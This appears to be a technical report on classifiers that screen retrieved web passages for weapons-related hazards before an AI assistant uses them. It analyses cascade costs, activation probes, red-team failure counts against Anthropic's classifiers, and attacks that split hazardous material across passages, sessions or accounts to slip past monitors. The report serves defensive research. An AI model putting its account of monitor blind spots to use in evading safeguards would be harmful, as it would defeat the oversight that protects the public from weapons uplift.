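The formula explains these savings fairly well. In the two-stage cascade, the first classifier used a third as much compute as the second and escalated about 10% of traffic, so the average compute was 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 of c₂. The first stage accounts for 77% of that, matching the share Cunningham and colleagues report. The final system replaced the first stage with a probe that uses almost no compute and escalated 5.5% of traffic, for an average of about 0.055 of c₂, which matches the eightfold saving they report. Newer models and better engineering, as well as the cascade, contributed a lot to the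 larger drop from 150 to 27.8.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final system adds roughly 1% to computation for traffic to Claude Opus 4, compared with 23.7% for the original 2025 classifiers. The 0.05% refusal rate comes from a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, most of which presumably had nothing to do with weapons or even science. If a retrieval filter wrongly flagged even 0.05% of passages, independently of one another, an agent that read 200 passages per task would lose at least one in about 10% of its tasks.

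### Why cascades save less on biology

The share of documents escalated to the classifier depends on the text, and it rises on the queries that most need screening. On O'Brien and colleagues' test set of scientific papers and rewrites, the keyword list's recall and precision imply that it matched about 73% of documents, including about 53% of the harmless ones. A cascade that cuts the classifier's work twelvefold on the general web would therefore cut it by less than half for a biologist whose searches return mostly harmless papers.

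A cascade costs more than the second stage alone when p, the share of passages the first stage escalates, is greater than 1 − c₁/c₂. If the first stage costs a third as much as the second, the limit is 67%. At 73%, the average cost would be 1.06 times c₂.

Other first stages have the same weakness. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI's safeguards for GPT-5 began with a fast classifier that detected any content related to biology. In a search tool for biologists, a classifier like that would escalate nearly everything. Anthropic's probe also flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

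Cascades also reduce waiting time less than they reduce computation. When the system scores ten passages together, the user waits for the second stage if even one of them needs it. If passages are independent, this happens in about 58% of batches when p is 8.4%, and in practically all batches when p is 73%. A provider should therefore measure the delay on biology searches separately, because the average over all users won't show it.

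The first stage also limits recall, since text it clears is not checked again. The keyword list has 98% recall, so adding a classifier that catches 95% of the hazardous text it receives gives about 93% recall overall.

A filter can escalate less if its first stage makes the easy decisions in both directions. Kramár and colleagues did this for cyberattack prompts with two thresholds. Their system passed prompts whose probe score fell below the lower threshold, flagged those above the higher one, and sent only those in between to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Escalating 8% of prompts gave a lower error rate than either the probe or Flash alone, though with wide error bars. A retrieval filter built this way would skip the second check on blatantly dangerous pages. It would skip fewer checks on harmless virology papers, which often score in the middle.

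### Activation probes read what the model reads

An activation probe scores each token using internal states the guarded model has already computed, so it adds very little computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on every layer of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, would take about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with four billion parameters would take about eight billion, over 20,000 times as many.

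Scores for single tokens are noisy, so the probe has to combine them, much as a page filter combines the scores of passages. The method matters a lot on long inputs. On Kramár and colleagues' attacks buried in long code, a simple probe that averaged over the whole input missed 99%. One that relied on the highest-scoring tokens missed none, but it also flagged 82% of long harmless prompts. The design they chose averages scores over windows of ten tokens and takes the highest average. It missed 3% and wrongly flagged 1.2%. A context filled with retrieved pages is also long and mostly harmless, so a probe for hazards would probably need a similar design.

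But the probe can't classify a passage until the model has processed it, so it can't do a retrieval filter's basic job of keeping the text from reaching the model. Xu and colleagues accordingly place detectors that use a model's activations among the defences that act after harmful content has entered the context.

If the probe flags a passage before the model has written anything, the system could still delete the passage and discard the internal states that came from it. The model would then have to reprocess all later text, because the states for that text also depend on the deleted passage. If the flagged passage was the first of 200, that is almost all the text. Once this is done, the model has no other record of the passage, so its answer can't draw on it. The check also has to finish before an agent takes its next step, since a search query or a saved note could contain details from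 the passage.

Probes also require access to the model's internal states. A company that builds a search assistant on another developer's model usually receives only the finished text, so it needs a separate classifier. It could attach a probe to a small open model that it runs itself, but paying for that model to process every passage would eliminate most of the saving.

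## What screening changes in the model's answers

Catching a dangerous passage changes the model's answer only if the model would have used that passage and could not have gotten the same help from other passages or its own knowledge. A hazard classifier can therefore catch 95% of dangerous passages without preventing 95% of dangerous answers.

For a given set of harmful questions, let u be the share for which the search returns at least one hazardous passage. Let a be the rate of harmful answers in those cases, and b the rate when every passage is harmless. If the filter turns a share R of the hazardous sets into harmless ones, the overall rate of harmful answers falls by

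R · u · (a − b).

A test on labelled passages can at best estimate R. The other three numbers depend on the questions, the pages and the model.

### The limit for a perfect filter

In *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, An, Zhang and Dredze (2025) measured u, a and b but did not test a filter. They put 5,592 harmful questions to eleven models, all from 2024 or earlier. Each model answered each question once without outside text and once with five paragraphs that a word-matching ranker had picked from English Wikipedia. When they supplied the paragraphs, they told the model to use only those. Llama Guard 2, an earlier version of Meta's safety classifier, classified each answer as safe or unsafe.

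Most of the models gave many more unsafe answers with retrieval. Llama-3-8B, a small model from Meta, went from 0.3% to 9.2%.

The researchers also checked whether dangerous text in the Wikipedia passages could explain the unsafe answers. They counted a passage as unsafe only if Llama Guard 2 and the larger Llama-3-70B both classified it as unsafe, and a set of five as unsafe if it contained at least one such passage. Only 5.3% of the sets were unsafe. Most of those were about malware, where an article on a famous old program could help answer a request for a new one. Llama-3-8B gave unsafe answers to 31.5% of the questions with an unsafe set and 7.9% of those with a safe set.

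These figures imply that even a perfect filter, which replaced every unsafe set with a safe one, would have cut Llama-3-8B's rate of unsafe answers only from 9.2% to about 7.9%, preventing roughly one unsafe answer in seven. A filter that caught 80% of the unsafe sets would have cut the rate to about 8.2%. If the system had refused to answer whenever it found an unsafe set, instead of replacing it, the rate would still have been about 7.5%.

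The following table repeats the calculation for five of the models. The first three columns of figures come from An and colleagues, and the last two follow from them:

| Model | Unsafe answers without retrieval | With safe passages | With unsafe passages | With retrieval, all questions | Share of unsafe answers a perfect filter would remove |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% | 1.0% | 32% |
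| Llama-3-70B | 1.8% | 6.9% | 34.6% | 8.4% | 18% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% | 9.2% | 14% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% | 12.8% | 11% |
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | 20.5% | 35.0% | 73.9% | 37.1% | 6% |

The filter would have removed the largest share of unsafe answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the most robust model in the study. Sonnet rarely gave an unsafe answer when the passages were safe, so hazardous passages accounted for a larger share of its few unsafe answers. That share is uncertain because it is based on only about 20 answers, but it suggests that a retrieval filter works well with good refusal training and can do little for a model that already answers most harmful questions.

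An and colleagues read a sample of the unsafe answers that followed safe passages. Sometimes the model put harmless information to a harmful use, such as turning a passage about police tracking vehicles by GPS into advice on evading pursuit. In other cases, as in the tests by Nawal and colleagues, it added material from its own knowledge, despite the instruction to use only the passages. The researchers suspect that a request to summarise sources differs so much from the examples in safety training that the training has less effect.

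A single passage was enough to change the models' behaviour, and more passages generally made unsafe answers more likely. If a filter removes one of five passages, the other four can still weaken the model's refusals.

### Does the limit apply to weapons knowledge?

The limit of 7.9% assumes that, after filtering, a question with an unsafe set would behave like an average question with a safe one. This is probably a little optimistic, because many of the unsafe sets concerned malware, one of the categories in which Llama-3-8B was most vulnerable even without retrieval.

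Labelling errors have the opposite effect. Because two judges had to agree before a passage counted as unsafe, the "safe" sets probably included some dangerous passages that a perfect filter would have removed. An and colleagues checked a sample by hand and were satisfied with the method. But guard models make many mistakes on technical text, and the study used the same one to judge both the passages and the answers.

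The choice of Wikipedia matters more than either of these problems. Wikipedia contains few step-by-step instructions for causing harm, so u was only 5.3%. A search tool that gets a question about making a virus more transmissible may find hazardous papers most of the time. If half of the sets had been unsafe, with everything else unchanged, Llama-3-8B's rate would have been 19.7%, and a perfect filter would have cut it to 7.9%, a reduction of 60% instead of 14%. The value of a could also be higher on the open web, because a full methods section offers more to copy than an encyclopedia article.

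The questions were also very different from requests for weapons knowledge. They covered 16 categories of general harm, including adult content, political campaigning and tailored financial advice. Removing passages can't do much to stop a model from writing a misleading speech about climate change, because the speech requires no rare information. It could matter more for a working laboratory protocol, which depends on details the model may not know. The judge also labeled answers only as safe or unsafe, so a vague answer and a complete set of instructions could both count as unsafe. The study would therefore not have detected a filter that reduced complete instructions to a vague answer.

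Some of the unsafe answers drew on knowledge in the model's weights. A model whose developers had removed the dangerous material from its training data would have less to add, although it could still read such material if a search tool supplied it, as the open-book experiment showed. For such a model, b should be close to zero on questions that need specialist knowledge, and nearly all the remaining danger would come through retrieval. A filter might then prevent most harmful answers instead of one in seven. This is a good reason to combine filtering with removing dangerous training data, but nobody appears to have tested the combination. Removing knowledge would also not prevent answers that put harmless passages to a harmful use.

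The 14% figure is therefore probably too low for biology and chemistry. It is more useful as a warning that a perfectly accurate filter can have a small effect, and that its effect depends heavily on what the search returns and what the model can already answer without searching.

### What developers disclose about tool results

Developers have published a fair amount about running classifiers on prompts and answers, but very little about whether they also run them on the text that tools return.

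Anthropic introduced its AI Safety Level 3 protections with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes classifiers that monitor the model's inputs and outputs in real time and block dangerous information. According to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the classifiers covered only biological weapons at first. The safeguards report does not mention search results or other tool results. The classifiers may have covered retrieved pages, since the model reads them as input, but the report's tests all use prompts and the model's answers to them.

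It is similarly unclear whether Anthropic's later exchange classifier processes retrieved pages. It would do so only if Anthropic includes them in the conversation it passes to the classifier.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), which covers an assistant that browses the web and uses other tools, gives the most specific description of screening. A fast classifier sends anything related to biology to a slower reasoning model, which looks for dangerous categories. The system runs on all of the agent's traffic and scans "user messages, external tool calls, and the final model output".

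Strictly speaking, a tool call is the request the model sends, such as a search query or a page address, and the text that comes back is the tool's result. The card does not specify whether "tool calls" includes results, and it describes the second stage as sorting the model's generated responses. OpenAI also stops the agent from visiting certain websites associated with harmful or illegal activity, but the description of this restriction does not mention scoring the text of each page.

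The card also acknowledges a weakness in checks on the final answer. Users could sometimes briefly see dangerous biological information in the agent's visible work before the system blocked the answer. OpenAI considers the risk limited because these glimpses are unlikely to contain enough detail. A retrieval filter would remove some of this risk, since the agent can't display a passage it never received.

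OpenAI's documents from 2026 describe more monitoring, mostly of things other than search results and retrieved passages. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) introduces activation classifiers, which monitor the model's internal states in sensitive domains and can stop an unsafe answer while the model is writing it. OpenAI also scans certain conversations to block unsafe outputs. An activation classifier could in principle flag a hazardous page as the model reads it, but the card's introduction presents it as a way to stop answers.

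OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra describes monitoring all of the model's tool use in products outside the company for misaligned behaviour, such as unauthorised actions. Reading a paper on virus transmission at a user's request is not misaligned, so such a monitor could work perfectly and still let the paper through. The overview doesn't mention screening retrieved text for hazards, though it is only a short summary of a much longer system card. That card, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), reports that the model resisted malicious instructions in third-party text in 99.79% of the company's tests, but those tests don't cover dangerous knowledge in the text.

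None of these descriptions confirms that a deployed assistant scores returned pages for biological or chemical hazard, though some assistants may. Anthropic redacted its published safeguards report, and OpenAI left out details that could help attackers. Keeping thresholds and categories secret makes sense because an attacker could use them. But an attacker would probably gain little from learning only that a provider scores retrieved pages, and outside researchers need to know this to judge where the gaps are.

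### Why separate tests of each layer don't add up

An assistant with a retrieval filter would have other safeguards too, so the filter reduces harm only by stopping what the others would have missed. Developers usually test each safeguard separately, which makes that reduction hard to measure.

Without screening, ChatGPT agent responded safely to 87.9% of difficult prompts from experts with doctorates relevant to biosafety. The fast classifier recognised 96.0% of biology-related content, and the reasoning model caught 83.8% of the dangerous content in its own test. If the layers failed independently, about 2.4% of the experts' prompts would get through all three layers (0.121 × (1 − 0.960 × 0.838)).

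That calculation isn't valid, because the three figures come from different test sets. The test for the reasoning model deliberately included jailbreaks that an earlier version had missed. The layers may also fail on the same prompts. Even if all three figures applied to the experts' prompts, the true rate could be anywhere from zero, if the monitor caught all of the model's errors, to 12.1%, if it caught none.

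Some safety evaluations test a model without the safeguards that surround it in use. OpenAI ran its main safety evaluations of GPT-6 Astra this way to check that the model behaves acceptably by itself. This is a sensible way to test a model, but it can't measure how much a filter adds.

A retrieval filter could add a lot when a user asks for an answer in code or spread over many innocent-looking steps, so that a classifier on the output doesn't recognise it. The web page behind the answer still arrives in plain language, however the user words the request. In other cases, the two classifiers probably overlap a lot. If the output classifier would block any answer that copies a dangerous protocol, catching the protocol earlier prevents few additional answers.

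Coverage matters as much as overlap. A filter has no effect on traffic that bypasses it, as with the contractors' chats that The Next Web reported on. Even a perfectly accurate filter that covers 90% of the searches that return hazardous text can prevent at most 90% of the harmful answers that depend on that text.

### Whole-system tests with people

Two trials have tested whole systems with people who had little or no background in biology. Neither measured the effect of a retrieval filter on its own, but together they show which comparison groups such a test needs.

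OpenAI tested ChatGPT agent by giving participants hour-long quizzes on producing anthrax and the plant toxin abrin. They took one quiz with search engines but no language model, and the other with both search engines and the agent. Average scores on the abrin quiz were 44.7% without the agent and 50.5% with it. On the anthrax quiz, they were 37.8% without it and 36.9% with it. The trial was large enough to detect only a large effect, and it found none.

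This result is reassuring about the product, but it doesn't show how much the safeguards contributed, because no group used the same agent with its safeguards turned off. The safeguards may have withheld crucial help, or the agent might have been of little use in an hour even without them.

Anthropic included the missing group in a smaller trial. Twenty-four people with scientific or technical backgrounds but no experience in biology each spent up to 16 hours planning how to obtain a dangerous virus. Eight had only internet search, eight had a model without safeguards, and eight had a model with safeguards and a tool that applied a known jailbreak for them. Experienced biosecurity staff graded the plans. The group whose model had no safeguards did significantly better than the other two, which did about equally well.

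The unrestricted model clearly helped, so the third group's poor results mean that the safeguards, or the jailbreak needed to get past them, removed most of the benefit. With eight people per group, the trial could easily have missed a modest remaining benefit, and Anthropic warns that the result may not apply to other jailbreaks. The safeguards were also used together, so the trial can't isolate the effect of any one of them.

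### The missing experiment

A direct test of a retrieval filter would give the same model the same queries, with live search, and turn only the filter on and off. Experts would grade the answers without knowing which condition had produced them. A few more conditions would make the result much easier to interpret:

| Condition | What it would help to measure |
|---|---|
| No search | How much harm retrieval adds in the first place |
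| Search, filter off | The starting point for measuring the filter's effect |
| Search, filter on | The reduction in harmful answers and the loss of useful ones |
| Search, same number of passages withheld at random | Whether the effect comes from detecting hazards or just from giving the model less text |
| Search, experts remove the hazardous passages | The limit for a perfect filter |

The random condition controls for the number of passages, because An and colleagues found that having fewer passages can itself make unsafe answers less likely. The expert condition would show whether the classifier's errors caused a disappointing result. If expert screening also barely reduced harmful answers, a better classifier would not help.

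The search has to be live because an agent reacts to what it finds. When the filter withholds a page, the agent may search again in different words and find a copy of it. A test on a fixed set of saved passages would miss this. The researchers should run the conditions at about the same time, since the web changes, and save every page so that others can check the labels. They should also repeat each query several times, because models give different answers to the same question.

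The number of queries needed depends mostly on how often they return hazardous pages. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 9.2% to 7.9% at the usual 5% significance level, the researchers would need roughly 7,300 answers in each condition. To detect a fall from 19.7% to 7.9%, they would need only about 130. Both estimates treat the conditions as independent, and comparing answers to the same queries should reduce the numbers somewhat. Because expert time is expensive, it would be better to use a few hundred queries that are likely to return hazardous pages than thousands of general ones.

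Grading should measure how much usable detail an answer contains. Anthropic's red-teaming did this with a scoring guide based on details that often appeared when an unrestricted model answered the same question. Graders of a filter test should also check whether each detail is correct and record whether it appears on a page the filter passed, a page it withheld, or neither. A detail found only on a withheld page probably came from the model's weights. This record would make it easy to separate the filter's failures from failures it could not have prevented.

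Testing single answers is also a poor way to measure how screening affects a whole project. In Anthropic's public challenge on chemical weapons, 339 people got past the classifiers on the first of eight questions, but only four did so on all eight. A filter that blocks a modest share of individual answers could therefore be much more effective against someone who needs dozens of answers. But someone who needs only one missing fact can keep rewording the question. The test should include complete, multi-step tasks as well as single questions.

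Harmless research queries need to be tested under the same conditions and should come from the subjects where false flags are most likely. When Anthropic retrained a classifier against new jailbreaks, for example, the share of advanced biology questions it wrongly blocked rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. Experts should grade the answers for accuracy and completeness, because counting refusals would miss confident answers based on incomplete results.

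A developer could supplement the expert test with a test on ordinary traffic. OpenAI forecasts a new model's behaviour by regenerating the last reply in past conversations, from users who allow this, and labelling the results automatically. When it tested the method on a model already in use, the forecast rates typically differed from the real ones by a factor of about 1.2. The same method could compare replies with the filter on and off. It would be better at finding where the filter makes replies less helpful to ordinary users than at measuring dangerous answers, which are too rare in normal traffic. Regenerating only the last reply would also miss changes in an agent's earlier searches.

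The researchers could run the experiment with the assistant's other safeguards off, to measure the filter's own effect, and again with them on, to measure what it adds in practice. They could also compare an ordinary model with one whose training data excluded dangerous biology. If the second model can get that knowledge mainly through retrieval, the filter should reduce its harmful answers much more than the ordinary model's.

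## Hazardous text divided among several passages

A filter that would withhold a complete protocol can let every part of it through when it scores the parts separately. The division can be accidental, because many systems cut pages into passages of fixed length, or deliberate, if someone spreads dangerous material over several pages or asks for it a little at a time. Accidental division is easier to deal with, because the parts come from one page and the system can record where it cut them.

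No published test appears to measure how much divided text gets past a retrieval filter. Undivided text is probably the bigger problem. In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, models gave harmful answers most often when one of the retrieved documents contained the answer. A filter that catches only undivided text would still help with some of the most dangerous searches.

### How weak evidence adds up

If p is the probability that a text is hazardous, its log-odds are ln(p/(1 − p)). They are 0 when p is 50% and negative when p is lower. Independent pieces of evidence add up on this scale.

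Suppose a set of four passages starts with log-odds of −5 of being hazardous, a probability of about 0.7%, and each passage raises the log-odds by 1.5. A classifier that scores each passage alone gives it log-odds of −3.5, or about 3%. Combining the four scores with noisy-OR gives about 11%. A classifier that scores all four together gets −5 + 4 × 1.5 = 1, or about 73%. Noisy-OR gives a much lower figure because it estimates the chance that at least one passage is hazardous by itself, while these passages can be hazardous together even if none is hazardous alone.

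The lower threshold of 0.0105 that O'Brien and colleagues used on training documents would flag all four of these passages. But if the scores are true probabilities, about 97% of passages that score 3% are harmless, and a search tool that withheld them all would be of little use to a biologist.

The system can also recover the 73% from the separate scores. It subtracts the starting value L₀ from the log-odds Lᵢ of each passage and adds up the differences:

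L = L₀ + Σ(Lᵢ − L₀)

This works only if the passages are independent, meaning that among hazardous sets, and among harmless ones, one passage's score doesn't help to predict another's.

This sum can be much too high for long pages. If 100 harmless passages each add 0.1 to the log-odds, the total is −5 + 10 = 5, a probability of about 99%. With a well-calibrated classifier, harmless text would lower the log-odds on average, but a classifier can easily score a whole subject slightly too high. The passages of a virology review also share much of their vocabulary, so the sum may count one weak clue 100 times.

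### Overlapping passages

Overlap is the simplest protection against accidental cuts. If passages of S words share O words with the next, any dangerous stretch of up to O words appears whole in at least one passage. A longer stretch of ℓ words, starting at a random point, appears whole with probability (S − ℓ + 1)/(S − O), up to a maximum of 1 and a minimum of 0. The table shows the results for 512-word passages:

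| Length of the dangerous stretch | No overlap | 128 words shared |
|---|---|---|
| 100 words | 81% | 100% |
| 200 words | 61% | 82% |
| 300 words | 42% | 55% |
| 600 words | 0% | 0% |

Overlap therefore works well for keeping a short recipe in one passage, but it hardly helps with a full methods section. When a cut does split hazardous text, the larger piece may still score above the threshold.

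Overlap increases the number of passages. Bennani and Moslonka (2026), in *A Systematic Analysis of Chunking Strategies for Reliable Question Answering*, give the increase as a factor of 1/(1 − r), where r is the shared fraction. This means 1.25 times as many passages at 20% overlap and 1.33 times as many with the settings in the table. They found that overlap did not measurably improve answers to questions about Wikipedia. *Parser, Chunking, and Embedding Interactions in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports a small benefit on Indian government regulations. With 256-token passages, a 32-token overlap raised the proportion of evidence found in the top five results from about 0.87 to 0.90, but a 64-token overlap did worse than a 32-token one.

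These studies measured how well a system finds answers, which may require less overlap between passages than finding hazards does. But the filter doesn't have to divide pages the same way the search engine does. A developer could index passages without overlap and run the classifier on overlapping windows of the same page.

A developer can also directly measure the loss from cutting pages into passages. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) does this for ordinary questions by recording, before any search, whether the correct answer survives the cutting. For hazards, the developer would cut up pages that the classifier flags when it scores them whole, score the passages, and count the pages with no flagged passage.

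### Re-joining passages from one page

When the ranking step picks several passages from one page, the filter can put them back in order and score them as one text. It needs only the page and position of each passage. This catches a protocol too long for the overlap between passages, if the parts together fit within the classifier's input limit. ModernBERT accepts roughly 6,000 words, or about a dozen 512-word passages.

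The filter should probably also check the passages between the retrieved ones. If the model is about to receive passages 12 and 14, passage 13 may show what the other two describe. But the filter will then sometimes withhold harmless passages because of a neighbour that the model would never have received. This matters less with an agent, which might request the neighbour next.

Re-joining takes fairly little compute because the combined text depends only on the page, so the system can score each section of a page once and save the result.

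Some search systems already use passages' positions to keep overlapping neighbours from filling the top results with near-duplicates. *Self-Conditioned Positional HNSW for Overlap-Aware Retrieval in Chunked-Document RAG Systems* (2026) describes a system that removes passages too close to one it has already chosen. As a side effect, the model is less likely to receive all of a protocol at once, but an agent can still collect the rest through later searches.

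Re-joining misses text that is divided among pages, and text can also be divided this way by accident. For example, many journals put a paper's detailed methods in a separate supplementary file, which a search tool may treat as a different page.

### Scoring the assembled context together

A classifier that scores all the text about to enter the model's context together can catch hazardous text whose parts come from different pages. This adds one classifier run per batch of results, on a longer input, and the system can rarely reuse the score.

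After a flag, the system can decide what to remove by leaving out each passage in turn and scoring the rest again, which takes ten more classifier runs for ten passages. In the example with four passages, removing any one lowers the log-odds to −0.5, a probability of 38%. With a threshold of 50%, withholding one passage would be enough, and the system could choose the one least relevant to the query.

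The classifier also needs suitable training data, because a set of single documents contains no examples of excerpts from unrelated pages placed side by side. The developer would need hazardous batches in which every passage looks mild, and harmless batches with just as many mild passages. Experts would have to label each batch as a whole, which takes longer than labelling single passages.

Harmless text can also cause classifier errors. She, Peterson and colleagues (2025), in *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?*, gave five guard models 6,795 harmful requests, first alone and then with five harmless Wikipedia documents attached. The documents changed the verdict in 10.9% of cases on average, and 72% of those changes were from right to wrong. Llama Guard 4 changed its verdict in 24% of cases. A single document caused most of the effect. Asking some of the models to reason for longer, or telling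 the guard models about the added context, helped only slightly.

The guards in this test had to judge the request, so the documents should have made no difference. Joint scoring is a different task because the classifier judges the documents themselves. Still, the result shows that harmless text can make a guard miss a hazard it would otherwise have caught. Joint scoring should therefore supplement passage scores, with the filter acting if either score crosses its threshold. This adds some false alarms, but it prevents nine harmless passages from masking a dangerous one that the classifier would flag on its own.

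### A running score over the session

An agent might read one part of a protocol after its third search and another after its thirtieth. Scoring each batch jointly would miss the combination, so the system needs some record of the whole session.

*Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik, 2026) defines the equivalent problem in conversations. The problem occurs when a conversation as a whole breaks the policy and each turn scores below the threshold on its own, but a score that also uses the earlier turns crosses its own threshold. The definition also applies to a session of searches if each batch of passages is treated as a turn.

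The most obvious solution is to rescore everything retrieved so far after each search. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (2026) describes a similar detector, which can update its risk score at every turn using the conversation so far. But the computation required grows quickly. If an agent runs 20 searches and reads ten passages from each, it reads 200 passages in total, while a classifier that rescores everything after each search has to process 2,100.

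Accuracy also varies a lot. Mishra and colleagues gave guard models complete conversations, and the models separated synthetic attacks from harmless conversations almost perfectly. On attacks written by people, Qwen3Guard still had an AUROC of 0.997, but a small version of Llama Guard 3 fell to 0.695. Those conversations had only three user turns each, far less text than a long research session.

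The same researchers found a flaw in an older test set. Every attack in it had three user turns and every harmless conversation had one, so a program could get a perfect result just by counting turns. To avoid this flaw, a test of session scores should use hazardous and harmless search sessions matched by length and subject.

A cheaper method keeps a single running number. Yan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDream*, use a standard statistical technique called a cumulative sum:

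Gₜ = max(0, Gₜ₋₁ + Λₜ − κ)

Here Λₜ is the log-odds from the latest turn, and κ is the average log-odds in harmless conversations. The system raises an alarm when G reaches a set level. Subtracting κ addresses the problem of the 100 harmless passages. If harmless passages average −4.9, setting κ to −4.9 cancels them out on average, while each of the four worrying passages at −3.5 still adds 1.4. Without the lower limit of 0, a long harmless start could push G so low that later evidence would not bring it back up.

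SafeDream reads the internal states of a small open model during conversations, and Yan and colleagues tested it on attempts to talk the model into harmful answers over several turns. On their main test set, using a cumulative sum lowered the false-positive rate from 13.8% to 7.9%, but it also lowered recall from 93.8% to 88.7%. The cumulative sum seems to make a detector flag less often and more accurately over long conversations. Nobody appears to have tried it on retrieved passages.

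The baseline κ has to suit the user's subject. If a virologist's harmless reading averages −4.5, a baseline of −4.9 adds an average of 0.4 per passage, and the total would pass an alarm level of 5 by the thirteenth passage. Raising κ for everyone would prevent this false alarm but would also discard more of the weak evidence the method is meant to collect.

### Keeping an inventory

A system can also record what kinds of information a user has obtained. In *Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026), experts list the components that each harmful project requires. A language model then checks which components appear in the assistant's answers in each session, and the system flags a user who has collected a large enough share of any list. Each component counts only once, so 100 passages with the same weak clue add no more than one does.

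The researchers compared the inventory with two other detectors on 336 scenarios. The harmful scenarios covered phishing and making an incendiary device. A detector that judged each session separately had 96.2% precision but only 44.6% recall. One that kept the 20 most suspicious messages from all of a user's sessions reached 72.0% recall, and the inventory reached 75.0%. Most of the improvement in recall therefore came from looking across sessions.

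An inventory misses any route to harm that the experts didn't list. Items are also never removed from it, so a chemist who uses an assistant every day for years could collect most of a list through ordinary work. The harmless material in the test came from public chats and failed attack attempts, which give little idea of how often this would happen to specialists.

### Patterns across accounts

Records of one session or one user don't help if the parts go to different accounts. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, studied this problem with agents working on cybersecurity tasks. An ordinary monitor, which judged one agent's context at a time, caught nearly all the tasks divided within a single conversation but only about 20% of those divided among separate contexts.

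The contrast suggests that a monitor can usually combine the parts if it receives all of them. Earlier work concentrated on this easier case. Brown and colleagues cite *Monitoring Decomposition Attacks in LLMs with Lightweight Sequential Monitors* (2025), by Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, as an example. A sequential monitor evaluates each new step together with the steps before it.

Brown and colleagues group contexts by embedding similarity to find related activity in different accounts. When the sum of a group's highest suspicion scores exceeds a threshold, a language model judges the related contexts together. This cascade adds almost no delay for about 99% of traffic.

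In simulated traffic with 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, the system caught 65.8% of the divided attacks and wrongly refused 1.47% of harmless conversations. The best ordinary monitor caught 55% at the same false-positive rate. With ten harmless conversations for every harmful one, the system caught 81% to 87% of the attacks, at false-positive rates of 2.4% to 3.1%. Deployed systems see a far higher proportion of harmless conversations than either simulation, so the advantage would probably be smaller in real use.

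Applying this method to retrieval would group accounts that read closely related technical passages. Accounts belonging to a university course or a research team would show much the same pattern. The provider would also have to store what its users read and compare it across accounts, and many users would reasonably object. Such a record seems easier to justify for a short list of extremely dangerous subjects than for biology in general.

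Researchers in retrieval security have paid little attention to defences of this kind. Xu and colleagues found that 31 of 64 papers on attacks, but only 2 of 56 on defences, dealt with effects spread over many queries or records. Those papers concern planted falsehoods and leaks of private data, and the gap may well be wider for weapons knowledge.

### Judging the answer with its context

A model that uses several passages to answer a question may put together a dangerous procedure whose parts were scattered among them. A classifier that judges the answer can then catch the procedure, even if the retrieval filter passed every passage.

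Cunningham and colleagues found that harmful requests split into fragments within a longer input could get past their earlier system, which checked inputs and outputs separately. They therefore adopted an exchange classifier, which judges the answer along with the conversation. It needed no special training because their existing input classifier also worked well on whole exchanges.

To compare the systems, they paid people to look for ways past them. A serious failure was an attack that got answers to more than five of eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, each with at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give. All of these figures come from attacks through prompts, not from retrieved pages:

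| System | Model it protected | Serious failures | Red-team queries | Failures per 100,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 13 | 695,000 | 1.9 |
| One exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.9 |
| Two-stage cascade of exchange classifiers | Claude Opus 4 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.9 |
| Production system with an activation probe | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 | about 198,000 | 0.5 |

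The counts are too small to be confident of Anthropic's claim that the first step, from separate classifiers to one exchange classifier, cut successful attempts by more than half. If the two systems had the same true failure rate, the exchange classifier would still do at least this well by chance about a quarter of the time. Together, the three newer systems had 8 failures in 993,000 queries. A result this good would occur by chance less than 5% of the time, which is better evidence that judging answers in context helps.

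But this calculation treats the queries as independent, and attackers often try many versions of one idea. The systems also protected different models, although the researchers think this matters little because the classifiers account for most of the robustness. The later systems used newer classifiers, and the questions and payments changed between rounds. Experts outside the paid programme also found attacks that worked against the two-stage cascade on all the questions, though this took considerable effort and automated tools.

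The exchange classifier has the advantage of not needing to track when each passage arrived. Its main disadvantage is that it acts late, so the developer should have it check an agent's search queries and saved files as well as the final answer. It also uses more computation than separate checks, unless it runs in a cascade. Like the other classifiers, it can make mistakes when given irrelevant text. In the test by She and colleagues, harmless documents changed 8.4% of verdicts on answers, and most of the changes the researchers checked by hand were for the worse.

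An exchange classifier also misses a procedure that the model provides in small parts across separate sessions. Detecting it requires a session or account record, which has the drawbacks described above.

### When every source is harmless

Sometimes no source contains any part of a dangerous text. One paper might report a property of a material and another an unrelated technique, and the danger might arise only when someone realises the two fit together. Each passage then adds nothing to the log-odds, so the sum stays at −5 however many passages the system counts.

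Mishra and colleagues describe a similar problem in privacy, where details that are harmless separately can become sensitive in combination. A database owner knows whose records to protect, but a retrieval filter has no equivalent list of dangerous discoveries. An inventory like Isak and Dressman's comes closest, but it covers only combinations that an expert has already thought of. Joint scoring could help only if the classifier could make the connection itself, and its training examples are hazardous texts that don't include conclusions nobody has written down.

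Withholding the sources would be a poor solution, because almost everyone who reads them has a harmless reason. Checking the model's answer is more likely to work, because the answer may be the first text to state the connection between them. But if the model only summarises the two papers accurately and the reader makes the connection, there is no hazardous text for a classifier to detect.
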